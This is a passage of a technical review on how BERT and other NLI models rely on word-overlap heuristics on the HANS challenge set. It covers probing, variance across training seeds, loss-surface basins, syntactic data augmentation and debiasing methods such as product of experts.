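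The human scores also suggest that the models' near-perfect results on entailed pairs don't reflect understanding. People got a quarter of those pairs wrong, while ESIM got almost none wrong, presumably because its answers never depended on working out what the sentences meant.

### Looking inside BERT

McCoy and colleagues suspected that BERT's errors came mostly from its training data, MultiNLI. Other research had found that BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet the fine-tuned model failed every subject-object swap. They concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical information, but that training on MultiNLI had not taught it well enough to use that information for inference. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data did raise BERT's scores sharply.

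If this is right, the heuristics should be absent before fine-tuning. Rajaee and colleagues tested this by rephrasing NLI as a fill-in-the-blank question, which BERT can answer without any NLI training. BERT scored 57.5% on the entailed half of HANS and 53.1% on the other half, barely above chance and with no strong preference for either answer. After training on a few dozen MultiNLI examples, it scored 98.3% on the entailed half and 3.3% on the other.

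A set of examples this small would probably include no pair with complete overlap, in which case BERT can't have learned the strict rule from it. BERT may have learned a looser link between shared words and entailment, or pretraining may have predisposed it to label similar sentences as entailment. Choosing training examples evenly across levels of overlap reduced the imbalance, but the results varied widely.

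Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, examined BERT's internal activations instead of its answers. They fine-tuned BERT Large on increasingly large samples of MultiNLI, using only entailments and contradictions, and applied two probes to each version. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input. They trained the supervised probe, a logistic regression, on the correct labels.

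The unsupervised probe, Contrast Consistent Search, received no labels. For each pair, the researchers gave BERT the question of whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Training searched for a direction in the activations that gives the two versions opposite values, on the assumption that only one can be true. The scores below come from layer 23 of 24.

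| Fine-tuning examples | Supervised, MultiNLI | Supervised, HANS | Unsupervised, MultiNLI | Unsupervised, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | Just above 50% | Just above 50% |
| 100 | 58% | 68% | 53% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 70% | 69% | 53% |
| 8,000 | 73% | 58% | 70% | 51% |
| 16,000 | 86% | 72% | 65% | 51% |
| 8,000 MultiNLI and 8,000 HANS | 83% | 83% | 84% | 65% |

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux use the gap between MultiNLI and HANS as a measure of the heuristics. With the supervised probe, the pretrained model showed no gap. One appeared only after fine-tuning on more than 1,000 examples, and it was widest in the last five layers. They conclude that BERT learns the heuristics during fine-tuning. Rajaee and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but the two studies differ greatly in how many examples this takes, perhaps partly because Rajaee and colleagues used a fill-in-the-blank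 prompt and looked at the model's answers.

The gap is a rather indirect measure. A low probe score on HANS could mean that BERT's activations encode word overlap instead of inference, but it could also mean that they encode less about these odd sentences in general. Separate scores for entailed and non-entailed pairs would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives only combined scores. The scores are also unstable. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux could not fully explain why the supervised HANS score fell to 58% and then recovered, and the unsupervised MultiNLI score after 16,000 examples ranged from 52% to 88% over five runs.

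Their more useful result is that the supervised probe reached 72% on HANS while the model's own answers were still at about chance. The activations contained some of the information needed for the right answer, but the model's output did not reflect it. The templates may have helped the probe, since a classifier trained on HANS labels can learn that "unless" goes with non-entailment. Still, the result fits McCoy and colleagues' guess that BERT has grammatical information it doesn't use.

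In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) traced the heuristic to particular parts of a smaller BERT. They pruned a model fine-tuned on MultiNLI, searching for small sets of components that still gave the full model's answers. They focused on attention heads, which control how much information each word takes from every other word. With 70% of the components removed, the model still scored 74% to 76% on MultiNLI but failed almost completely on the non-entailed HANS pairs they tested.

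The same nine heads survived in every pruned version, and four of them mainly linked words that appear in both sentences. These nine were in place before the model began to improve on HANS. It improved as other heads began to build on their output.

Removing the nine heads made the model's HANS results much worse, perhaps because correct answers also start from matching words. To see that "The doctor paid the actor" doesn't follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor", one has to notice that both sentences mention the same two people before working out who paid whom.

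## How much HANS accuracy varies between training runs

When McCoy and colleagues tested BERT on HANS in 2019, it got every subject-object swap wrong, but another training run could have given a very different score. McCoy, Min and Linzen showed this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by fine-tuning BERT Base on MultiNLI 100 times. All the runs used the same pretrained network and training pairs. They differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the pairs, both set by the random seed.

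The runs performed very similarly on MultiNLI. Accuracy on the matched development set ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on another 526. Some of those 526 have doubtful labels. Others are naturally occurring examples of the mistakes HANS tests for, such as a premise in which a man leaves Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud, paired with the hypothesis that he borrowed Whitebelly.

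On the non-entailed half of HANS, the runs differed enormously.

| Non-entailed pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all five templates | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| Overlap: subject-object swap | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Overlap: prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Overlap: relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
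| Overlap: conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Overlap: passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
| Subsequence, all five templates | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
| Constituent, all five templates | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |

The 0% on subject-object swaps from 2019 was at the bottom of BERT's range, so it overstates how badly BERT usually does. BERT failed consistently on passives, with none of the 100 runs scoring above 4%. The broader finding about heuristics also holds up. The best run scored only 55% on the overlap pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and every run scored at least 93% on each group of entailed pairs.

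### What MultiNLI leaves undecided

Training on MultiNLI does little to favor a correct rule over the overlap heuristic, because only about seven in 10,000 training pairs contradict the heuristic, by McCoy and colleagues' count. If the development set has the same proportion, a run that got all of these pairs right would score less than a tenth of a percentage point higher in accuracy than a run that got them all wrong. Two runs can therefore follow quite different rules and still have the same MultiNLI score.

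McCoy, Min and Linzen describe this variation in terms of the loss surface. The loss is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and the height of the surface is the loss at each possible setting of the network's weights. They suggest that the surface has many low points that are about equally good for MultiNLI, so the starting weights and the data order determine which one a run reaches. They propose either models with stronger built-in preferences or training data that covers more constructions.

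*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found similar variation in language models trained on data that fit two rules, one based on word order and one on sentence structure. Accuracy on familiar data was the same for every seed, but accuracy on sentences that separate the rules often varied from seed to seed and during training. Only runs in which the model fully adopted one rule were stable. The composition of the training data affected how often runs were stable, which supports the idea that ambiguous data at least partly cause the variation.

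### Pairs that succeed and fail together

Ambiguity alone doesn't explain why the average moves so much. If each run guessed separately on every HANS pair, the lucky and unlucky guesses would mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, worked out what happens when they don't. Let *C*ᵢ be 1 if a run labels pair *i* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Accuracy on *n* pairs is the average of the *C*ᵢ, and its variance across seeds is

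Var(accuracy) = (1/n²) · [ Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) ]

The first sum measures how much individual predictions vary between runs. The second measures how strongly predictions tend to be right or wrong together in the same runs.

Suppose a template supplies 1,000 pairs and models label each one correctly in half of all runs, so each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the pairs are independent, every covariance is zero. The variance of accuracy is then 1,000 × 0.25 / 1,000² = 0.00025, which is a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If the pairs are perfectly correlated, every covariance is also 0.25. Each run then scores either 0% or 100%, so the variance of accuracy is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 50 points. Adding more pairs reduces the standard deviation only in the independent case.

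The subject-object swaps lie between these extremes. Their mean accuracy is 19%, so if the 1,000 pairs were independent, the standard deviation would be at most 1.2 points. The actual standard deviation is 17 points. A modest average correlation between pairs, about 0.19 if all are equally hard, is enough to produce this.

Accuracy on the five overlap templates also tends to rise and fall together across runs. The standard deviation for the whole group is 12 points, close to the 13 expected if the templates were perfectly correlated and well above the 6 or so expected if they varied independently. A run that does well on swaps therefore tends to do well on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions too. This suggests that the seed affects something fairly general, perhaps how much the model's predictions depend on who did what to whom, rather than affecting each template separately.

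Zhou and colleagues measured both parts of the variance with ten runs of BERT Base, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI together. The table gives square roots, so the total variance is the sum of the squares of the two right-hand columns.

| Test set | Standard deviation of accuracy | From individual predictions | From covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI matched | 0.24 points | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 points | 0.10 | 1.51 |
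| Numerical stress test | 3.76 points | 0.33 | 3.74 |

Individual predictions account for over half of the variance on MultiNLI and less than 1% on HANS. Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations between HANS pairs, and the correlations formed clear blocks that matched the templates. They also print the two HANS pairs with the highest covariance, 0.278, but this is weak evidence because 0.278 is the highest value that ten runs can produce, and a few of the roughly 450 million possible combinations would reach it by chance.

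The HANS figure of 1.51 points is much smaller than the 12 points for non-entailed overlap pairs because it covers the whole dataset. Those pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so a 12-point change in accuracy on them changes the total by only 2 points. Runs that do better on non-entailed pairs also tend to do worse on entailed ones, which partly offsets the change.

Accuracy varies much less between training runs when image classifiers are tested on familiar data. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Assuming that errors were independent, he predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points and measured 0.149. Runs that did well on half of the test photographs did almost no better than average on the other half, so their advantage was luck. He found that this pattern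 breaks down when the test data differ from the training data, as they do with HANS. A BERT run that scores 66% on swaps would probably do about as well on a thousand new swaps from the same template, so the gap between it and a run that scores 0% reflects a real difference between the models.

### Separate basins

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for these differences in the loss surface, using the same 100 BERT models. They took the weights of two models, θ_A and θ_B, and tested the networks on the straight line between them:

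θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α running from 0 to 1

The first comparison used the five best and five worst models on the non-entailed overlap pairs. Blending the weights of two good models, or of two bad ones, kept the MultiNLI loss low. Blending a good model with a bad one produced a barrier of higher loss partway between the two. The good and bad models therefore seem to lie in separate basins, or valleys, of the loss surface.

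They then grouped all 100 models by the barriers between them. The 88 models in the larger cluster averaged 30.1% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, and the 12 in the smaller one averaged 9.6%. Juneja and colleagues call the better models "generalizing", though they still got about 70% of these pairs wrong. Models in the larger cluster appear to use sentence structure, but they also tend to adopt the constituent heuristic, which requires recognising a clause. Models in the smaller cluster behave more like bag-of-words models. They did better on the non-entailed constituent pairs, probably because they had not learned to pick out clauses.

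The difference between the two basins accounts for only about 30% of the variance in overlap accuracy, as calculated from the size, mean and standard deviation of each cluster. Most of the remaining variance is among the 88 models in the larger cluster, whose scores have a standard deviation of 11 points. A model's distance from the centre of each cluster predicts its score better than cluster membership alone.

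The smaller cluster also had lower MultiNLI accuracy, at 83.9% against 84.4%, a sizeable gap given how little the runs vary. Its models may therefore simply be worse in general. Juneja and colleagues reply that models that avoid the constituent heuristic tend to do worse on MultiNLI, which would be surprising if only general quality mattered. This is a good reply, but they measured the barriers and MultiNLI accuracy on the same data, which makes the link between the two harder to judge.

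A run in the worse basin may stay there even with longer training. In a similar experiment on paraphrases, models near the boundary drifted towards the better cluster, while those deep inside the worse one moved further into it. Training the classifier alone before fine-tuning all of BERT removed most of the barriers but changed the spread of HANS scores only slightly. This also suggests that the basins are not the main source of the variation. RoBERTa, which was pretrained for longer, did better on the overlap pairs and formed no clear clusters.

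Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, studied where in the network the models diverge. They took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on the overlap pairs and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. When they joined the models at an early layer, MultiNLI accuracy barely fell, whichever models they used. When more than three quarters of the layers came from the first model, accuracy fell considerably if one model was from the best ten and the other from the worst ten, but not if both were from the same group.

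A separate comparison of the models' internal activations also showed the difference in the later layers. This fits the probing results of Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux, who found the largest gap between MultiNLI and HANS in the last five layers of BERT Large. Brown and colleagues needed only MultiNLI data to tell the groups apart, so a researcher could perhaps spot a suspicious run without building a challenge set. However, they did not try to sort the 80 models in between, which would be a harder test.

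Even a single training run can produce a model whose subnetworks generalise differently. Bhaskar and colleagues pruned one fine-tuned RoBERTa in several ways, removing half of its components each time. The resulting subnetworks had similar MultiNLI accuracy but different HANS accuracy.

### How many runs a comparison needs

If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation *s*, the average of *k* runs has a standard error of

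s / √k

For the non-entailed overlap pairs, *s* is 12 points, so the standard error is 5.4 points with five runs, 3.8 with ten and 1.2 with all 100.

When two methods have the same standard deviation *s* and each is run *k* times, the standard error of the difference between their means is *s*√(2/*k*). With one run each, this is 17 points. A method that is truly 10 points better would then score worse in about 28% of comparisons, assuming roughly normal scores. One run of each method isn't enough to rank them unless the gap is very large. Some of the published gains from debiasing methods, which retrain models to avoid the heuristics, may be no larger than this noise.

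One can turn the formula around to find how many runs are needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* points at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

k = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / d² ≈ 15.7 · s² / d²

| Non-entailed pairs | s | Standard error, 5 runs | Runs per method to detect 10 points | Runs per method to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 17 | 7.6 | 46 | 182 |
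| Lexical overlap, all | 12 | 5.4 | 23 | 91 |
| Constituent, all | 4 | 1.8 | 3 | 11 |

The smallest of these numbers are a little too low, because *s* is hard to estimate from only a few runs. A method may also change the spread, so researchers should report each method's standard deviation rather than use BERT's.

Fewer runs are enough to detect large differences in the overall HANS score. Zhou and colleagues' ten runs of RoBERTa Large averaged 75.9%, compared with 62.3% for BERT Base. The standard error of that difference is about 0.6 points, so chance can't explain it.

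Average accuracy over several runs is a better measure of a method than its best run. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the best of many BERT runs scored well above the expected score of a single run, especially on small datasets. On subject-object swaps, the average accuracy was 19%, but the best run reached 66%. Reporting only the best run also unfairly favors whichever method was run more times.

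The MultiNLI score also doesn't show which run to keep. Zhou and colleagues found that it had little correlation with HANS accuracy during training. When they used 80% of HANS to choose when to stop training and tested on the other 20%, BERT's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation fell only from 1.57 to 1.51 points. They recommend reporting the two parts of the variance separately, because a large covariance suggests that many test items are near-duplicates for the model. More runs don't fix this, because HANS has only 30 templates.

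### Larger models and different prompts

Zhou and colleagues found no simple relationship between a model's size and how much its HANS accuracy varied between training runs. BERT Large varied slightly more than BERT Base, with a standard deviation of 1.78 points, and both sizes of RoBERTa varied by about 1 point. ESIM varied least, at 0.15 points, because it almost always answers "entailment", even when that is wrong.

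Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, tested much larger models from the OPT family, using ten different draws of 16 labelled MultiNLI pairs. When the pairs were given as solved examples in a prompt, the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, did well on HANS's overlap pairs in only four of the ten draws. Fine-tuning on the pairs often worked better for the larger models, but this was partly because HANS scores were used to choose when to stop training, which would not be possible with a truly new kind of text. Each draw contained different examples, whereas the 100 BERT runs all used the same data, so the two spreads aren't directly comparable.

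Mosbach and colleagues also found that 50 random HANS pairs were enough to tell good stopping points from bad ones. Scores on those 50 correlated at 0.99 with scores on the full set. This makes sense if models get the pairs right or wrong together, since a small sample then contains most of the information in the full set.

Increasing a model's size can change the share of training runs that learn a skill, rather than narrowing the spread of scores evenly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the top of a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with random weights and retrained it with 80 seeds on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. At one mixture, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version split into two groups. Some scored near 0% because they never learned the required answer format, and the others scored at least 25%, which is chance.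 All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored about 25% or higher. The average over runs like these can rise smoothly with size even though each run either learns the skill or doesn't. HANS may not follow the same pattern, because learning an answer format is much simpler than learning to ignore word overlap.

Recent studies of fine-tuning suggest that scores on ordinary benchmarks are fairly steady between runs. In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026), a baseline using Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters varied by 0.3 to 0.8 points over three runs on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and programming. Scores vary more on small datasets such as the entailment corpus RTE, for which *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance that implies a standard deviation of about 4 points.

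Behaviour that the training data don't directly target seems to vary more between runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model five times on the same data, and its harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that some cognitive biases nearly vanished with one seed and were strong with another. None of these studies used HANS, and three to five runs are too few to reveal a spread like BERT's, so they don't show how much a current model's HANS accuracy would vary.

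A model used without fine-tuning has no fine-tuning seed, but its HANS accuracy can still depend on the prompt. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a 530-billion-parameter model did distinctly better on HANS when the solved examples in its prompt used the same kind of construction as the test pair. The wording of the prompt mattered less in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021), where HANS accuracy with a different template was still about 62% before fine-tuning and below 55% after fine-tuning on 512 examples.

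Some apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven language models with 12 prompt templates and found that scores varied much less when another model judged the answers than when a program required an exact match or compared the probabilities of fixed answers. Mosbach and colleagues compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so their prompted results may vary more than the model's judgements did.

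An average can also obscure other differences. *Say It Another Way* (2025) found that changing the grammatical voice of questions lowered Gemma3-12B's accuracy on abstract algebra by nearly 12%, while substituting synonyms raised its accuracy on econometrics by more than 5%. Testing several prompts and dividing by √*k* gives a fair idea of how much wording matters for one model, but it doesn't measure how much the result would change if the developer pretrained the model again. McCoy, Min and Linzen suspected that repeating BERT's pretraining would have made their 100 runs vary even more.

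## Retraining models against the overlap heuristic

McCoy and colleagues suspected that BERT has the grammatical knowledge HANS requires, but that training on MultiNLI does little to make it use that knowledge. Retraining can test this. If adding a few counterexamples to the training set corrects the failure, the model already had the capacity, and the original training set caused the failure.

Their first experiment added 30,000 new pairs to MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs. They generated the new pairs from HANS's own 30 templates, but none was identical to a HANS pair. The retrained BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and ESIM scored at least 99% on each. ESIM had almost always answered "entailment" before retraining, so its improvement shows that it too could learn to tell entailment from non-entailment when the training data required it.

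The decomposable attention model lacks the capacity to handle some of these pairs because it ignores word order. Even after retraining, it got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right. It reached 100% on the non-entailed constituent pairs, where a single word such as "unless" or "probably" is enough to determine the answer. The added pairs also lowered its MultiNLI accuracy from 72.4% to 66.0%, while BERT and ESIM each gained 0.3 points.

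### Withheld templates

BERT could have reached 100% by memorising the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each, they left six templates out of the added pairs and tested the model on those six. The table gives some of BERT's scores.

| Withheld template | Follows? | Trained on MultiNLI only | Trained with the other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | No | 0% | 100% |
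| "Probably the artists saw the authors" / "The artists saw the authors" | No | 8% | 84% |
| "Certainly the lawyers resigned" / "The lawyers resigned" | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| "Unless the senators ran, ..." / "The senators ran" | No | 50% | 100% |
| "Because the banker ran, ..." / "The banker ran" | Yes | 100% | 3% |
| Passive premise, roles reversed | No | 0% | 0% |
| Passive premise, roles kept | Yes | 100% | 0% |

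BERT's most impressive result was on the adverbs. McCoy and colleagues withheld both adverb templates at once, so none of the added pairs opened with "probably" or "certainly", yet BERT told the two apart. They suggest that the other templates taught BERT not to apply the constituent heuristic blindly, so it relied on the adverb itself. BERT did worse on "unless" and "because". It had seen neither template and labeled nearly every pair of both kinds as non-entailment.

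BERT failed differently on the passives. When McCoy and colleagues withheld the entailed passives from training, the data still contained the non-entailed ones, and BERT went from accepting every entailed passive to rejecting every one. It had apparently learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

When BERT had not seen the template being tested, its average accuracy rose from 12% to 56% on the 15 non-entailed templates and fell from 98% to 73% on the 15 entailed ones. Overall accuracy went from 55% to about 64%, so most of the improvement to 100% depended on seeing the same templates in training. BERT's scores vary so much between runs that the middling results for single templates mean little.

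McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on a set by Dasgupta and colleagues that uses comparatives, a construction absent from HANS. In one pair, a cat is "not more nasty" than a dog, and the hypothesis swaps the two animals. Training on the HANS-like pairs raised BERT's accuracy on short non-entailed comparatives from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the long ones improved less because most HANS sentences are short. BERT still got every entailed comparative right, so it had not simply become more likely to answer "non-entailment".

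### Swapping subjects and objects in MultiNLI sentences

McCoy and colleagues left open how many counterexamples a model needs. A team that included McCoy and Linzen studied this in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, using sentences from MultiNLI instead of templates. They reasoned that if BERT already represents sentence structure and has only failed to connect it with inference, a few examples of one construction should also improve its performance on others. If its representations are inadequate, BERT would have to learn each construction separately, from many more examples.

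They searched MultiNLI's parse trees for sentences with a full noun phrase as subject and another as object, and transformed each sentence in two ways. Inversion swaps the subject and object. Passivisation rewrites the sentence in the passive, with or without swapping the roles. For example, the hypothesis "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" could become the premise of three new pairs:

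| Transformation | New hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection | Neutral |
| Passivisation | 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection | Entailment |
| Passivisation with roles swapped | This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos | Non-entailment |

Another version kept the original MultiNLI premise and transformed only the hypothesis. The procedure is crude: it turns a sentence about a carriage making a lot of noise into one about noise making a carriage, and it labels "The seller met the buyer" neutral after "The buyer met the seller", even though the two sentences mean the same thing. The researchers added 101, 405 or 1,215 pairs to the training set, and MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84% in each case.

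Inversion worked best when the original hypothesis became the new premise. The scores below are averages over 15 runs for each size, and the baseline is the 100 runs from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*.

| HANS pairs | No added pairs | 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-entailed: all overlap | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| Non-entailed: subject-object swap | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
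| Non-entailed: prepositional phrase | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Non-entailed: relative clause | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Non-entailed: passive | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Non-entailed: all subsequence | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| Non-entailed: all constituent | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| Entailed: all overlap | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |

Four hundred added pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, fixed BERT's errors on sentences with subject and object swapped. They also helped with relative clauses and prepositional phrases, which is hard to explain unless BERT already had much of the grammar it needed. Adding pairs with shuffled words and random labels didn't help, so weakening the link between overlap and entailment doesn't by itself explain the benefit.

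Accuracy fell on the entailed pairs. Averaged over both labels, accuracy on the overlap pairs rose from 62% to 75%, much less than the 45-point gain on the non-entailed ones. The same average barely changed for the subsequence and constituent pairs.

BERT still scored only 1% on HANS's non-entailed passives after 1,215 passivised pairs were added to its training data. The researchers suggest that BERT may learn to use word order only when a marker such as "by" is present, or that it may represent passives poorly after pretraining. The direction of the examples may also matter, because the added pairs have an active premise and a passive hypothesis, while the HANS pairs have the reverse. McCoy and colleagues' first experiment showed that BERT can learn the HANS passives when its training data includes both labels.

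### Product of experts

Debiasing methods keep the existing training pairs but change how much the model learns from each. The best known is the product of experts, which *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) and *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) both applied to NLI.

The experimenter starts by training a weak model that can learn only the shortcut. For HANS, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier whose inputs included the share of hypothesis words found in the premise and whether the hypothesis is an unbroken run of premise words. They then froze it and trained the main model on the combined prediction

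p_combined = softmax(log p_bias + log p_main)

Product-of-experts training multiplies the main model's and the weak model's probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to one. The loss depends on this combined prediction, but training changes only the main model. At test time the experimenter discards the weak model.

Suppose that every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and that the weak model assigns a high probability to entailment while the main model assigns similar probabilities to each label.

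| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Main model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.450 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Combined (product divided by 0.475) | 0.947 | 0.032 | 0.021 |

The gradient determines how far training moves the main model's score for each label. Its size is one minus the predicted probability for the correct label, and the predicted probability for any other label. If this pair is an entailment, ordinary training raises the entailment score by 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, but training with the product raises it by only 1 − 0.947 = 0.053. If the pair is neutral, ordinary training lowers the entailment score by 0.50, and training with the product lowers it by 0.947.

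In ordinary training, then, a supporting pair and a counterexample have equal weight, so the more numerous supporting pairs push the model toward the heuristic. Under the product, a counterexample has as much weight as about 18 supporting pairs. MultiNLI has about 17 supporting pairs for each counterexample that the negation shortcut can't explain, so with these numbers the two would roughly balance and the main model would gain little by learning the heuristic.

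Clark and colleagues justify the formula with Bayes' rule. Call the shortcut features *b* and everything else about the pair *r*. If *b* and *r* are independent once the label *y* is known, then

p(y | b, r) ∝ p(y | r) · p(y | b) / p(y)

MultiNLI's labels are balanced, so p(y) is constant and drops out. The weak model supplies p(y | b), which leaves the main model to learn p(y | r), which doesn't rely on the shortcut.

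The independence assumption often fails, and the main model may then overcorrect. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding an artificial cue to MultiNLI hypotheses, along with a marker indicating when the cue was reliable. When the cue was random, an unbiased model would give the cued label an average probability of one third. The model trained with the product gave it 22.5%, because it had learned to lower the probability of the label the weak model predicted.

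They therefore tried a variant called Learned-Mixin, which multiplies log p_bias by a weight that the main model sets for each pair. The model can cancel this term by setting the weight to zero, so another version, Learned-Mixin +H, adds a penalty that discourages this. Their simplest alternative, reweighting, multiplies each pair's loss by one minus the weak model's probability for the correct label, without combining the models' predictions. This factor is 0.10 for the entailed pair above and 0.95 for the neutral one.

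### Results on HANS and MultiNLI

He and colleagues report F1 scores for each label, which aren't comparable with accuracy. A model that always answers "entailment" gets an F1 of 67 on the entailed pairs and 0 on the others. But HANS has equal numbers of both, so if a model gets a fraction *a* of the entailed pairs right and a fraction *b* of the rest,

F1(entailed) = 2a / (2 + a − b) and F1(non-entailed) = 2b / (2 + b − a)

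Solving for *a* and *b* gives the approximate accuracies in the last three rows. All the models are BERT Base.

| Training method | Reported by | Entailed | Non-entailed | HANS overall | MultiNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clark and colleagues | 98% | 26% | 62% | 84.2% |
| Reweighting | Clark and colleagues | 78% | 61% | 69% | 83.5% |
| Product, overlap features | Clark and colleagues | 65% | 71% | 68% | 83.0% |
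| Learned-Mixin +H | Clark and colleagues | 96% | 36% | 66% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary | He and colleagues | 100% | 4% | 52% | 84.5% |
| Product, overlap and negation features | He and colleagues | 92% | 45% | 69% | 81.7% |
| Product, hypothesis-only weak model | He and colleagues | 98% | 36% | 67% | 84.3% |

The gains on non-entailed pairs are large, but for Clark and colleagues' product method, lower accuracy on entailed pairs offsets much of the gain. On the lexical overlap pairs, the method lowered BERT's accuracy over both labels from 73% to 68%. The overall improvement came from the subsequence and constituent pairs. Plain reweighting did slightly better than the product method and reduced MultiNLI accuracy by less.

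The last row is odd because a weak model that never sees the premise can't detect overlap, yet using it brought He and colleagues' BERT almost as high as using overlap features did. This may be because they trained the debiased models for eight passes through the data and the ordinary one for only four, and longer training alone can improve HANS accuracy.

Results were much worse when He et al. removed every training pair that their overlap-and-negation model classified correctly. BERT's MultiNLI accuracy fell to 51.7%, and it predicted "non-entailment" for nearly every HANS pair.

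Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, objected that down-weighting easy pairs also stops the model from learning whatever else those pairs could teach. Their method, confidence regularisation, keeps every pair but makes the model less sure of the easy ones. They train an ordinary BERT as a teacher, then soften its prediction *p* for each pair:

softened p_j = p_j^(1 − β) / Σ_k p_k^(1 − β)

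Here β is the probability the weak model assigns to the correct label. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 and β is 0.9, the softened probabilities are about 0.42, 0.30 and 0.28. A second BERT then learns to match these, so it still learns to predict entailment, but with low confidence.

In Utama and colleagues' tests, confidence regularisation raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1% and left accuracy on the matched MultiNLI development set at 84.3%. The product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS, but its scores varied about twice as much between runs. Confidence regularisation seems the better choice if MultiNLI accuracy matters, though it too improved accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs only slightly, from 72.4% to 73.3%.

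Ordinary fine-tuning can match the HANS scores of debiased models. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned BERT Base with two pieces of training software. The model averaged 54% on HANS with the first and 69% with the second, which they used for 16 runs of four passes through the data. MultiNLI accuracy was about 84% with both. A debiasing method therefore needs to be compared with a baseline trained with the same software for the same length of time.

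Bhargava and colleagues didn't test the product of experts, but they got poor results from three other methods. HANS accuracy stayed near chance when they encoded the premise and hypothesis separately, and when they used HEX, which tries to remove the shortcut from BERT's final representation. Training small layers added inside a frozen BERT did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Larger models and longer training worked better. They cite Tu and colleagues, who found that longer training helps because the model slowly learns from the few HANS-like pairs in MultiNLI, and that it doesn't help when those pairs are removed. This again suggests that the data contains a weak signal, which pretraining helps a model pick up.

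### Tuning on HANS and knowing the bias in advance

HANS has no development set, so a researcher who adjusts a method by its HANS score is tuning on the test set. Clark and colleagues set the penalty in Learned-Mixin +H this way, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) makes the same criticism. It reports gains of 4.4 points from the product of experts and 7.4 from a related loss function, DFL.

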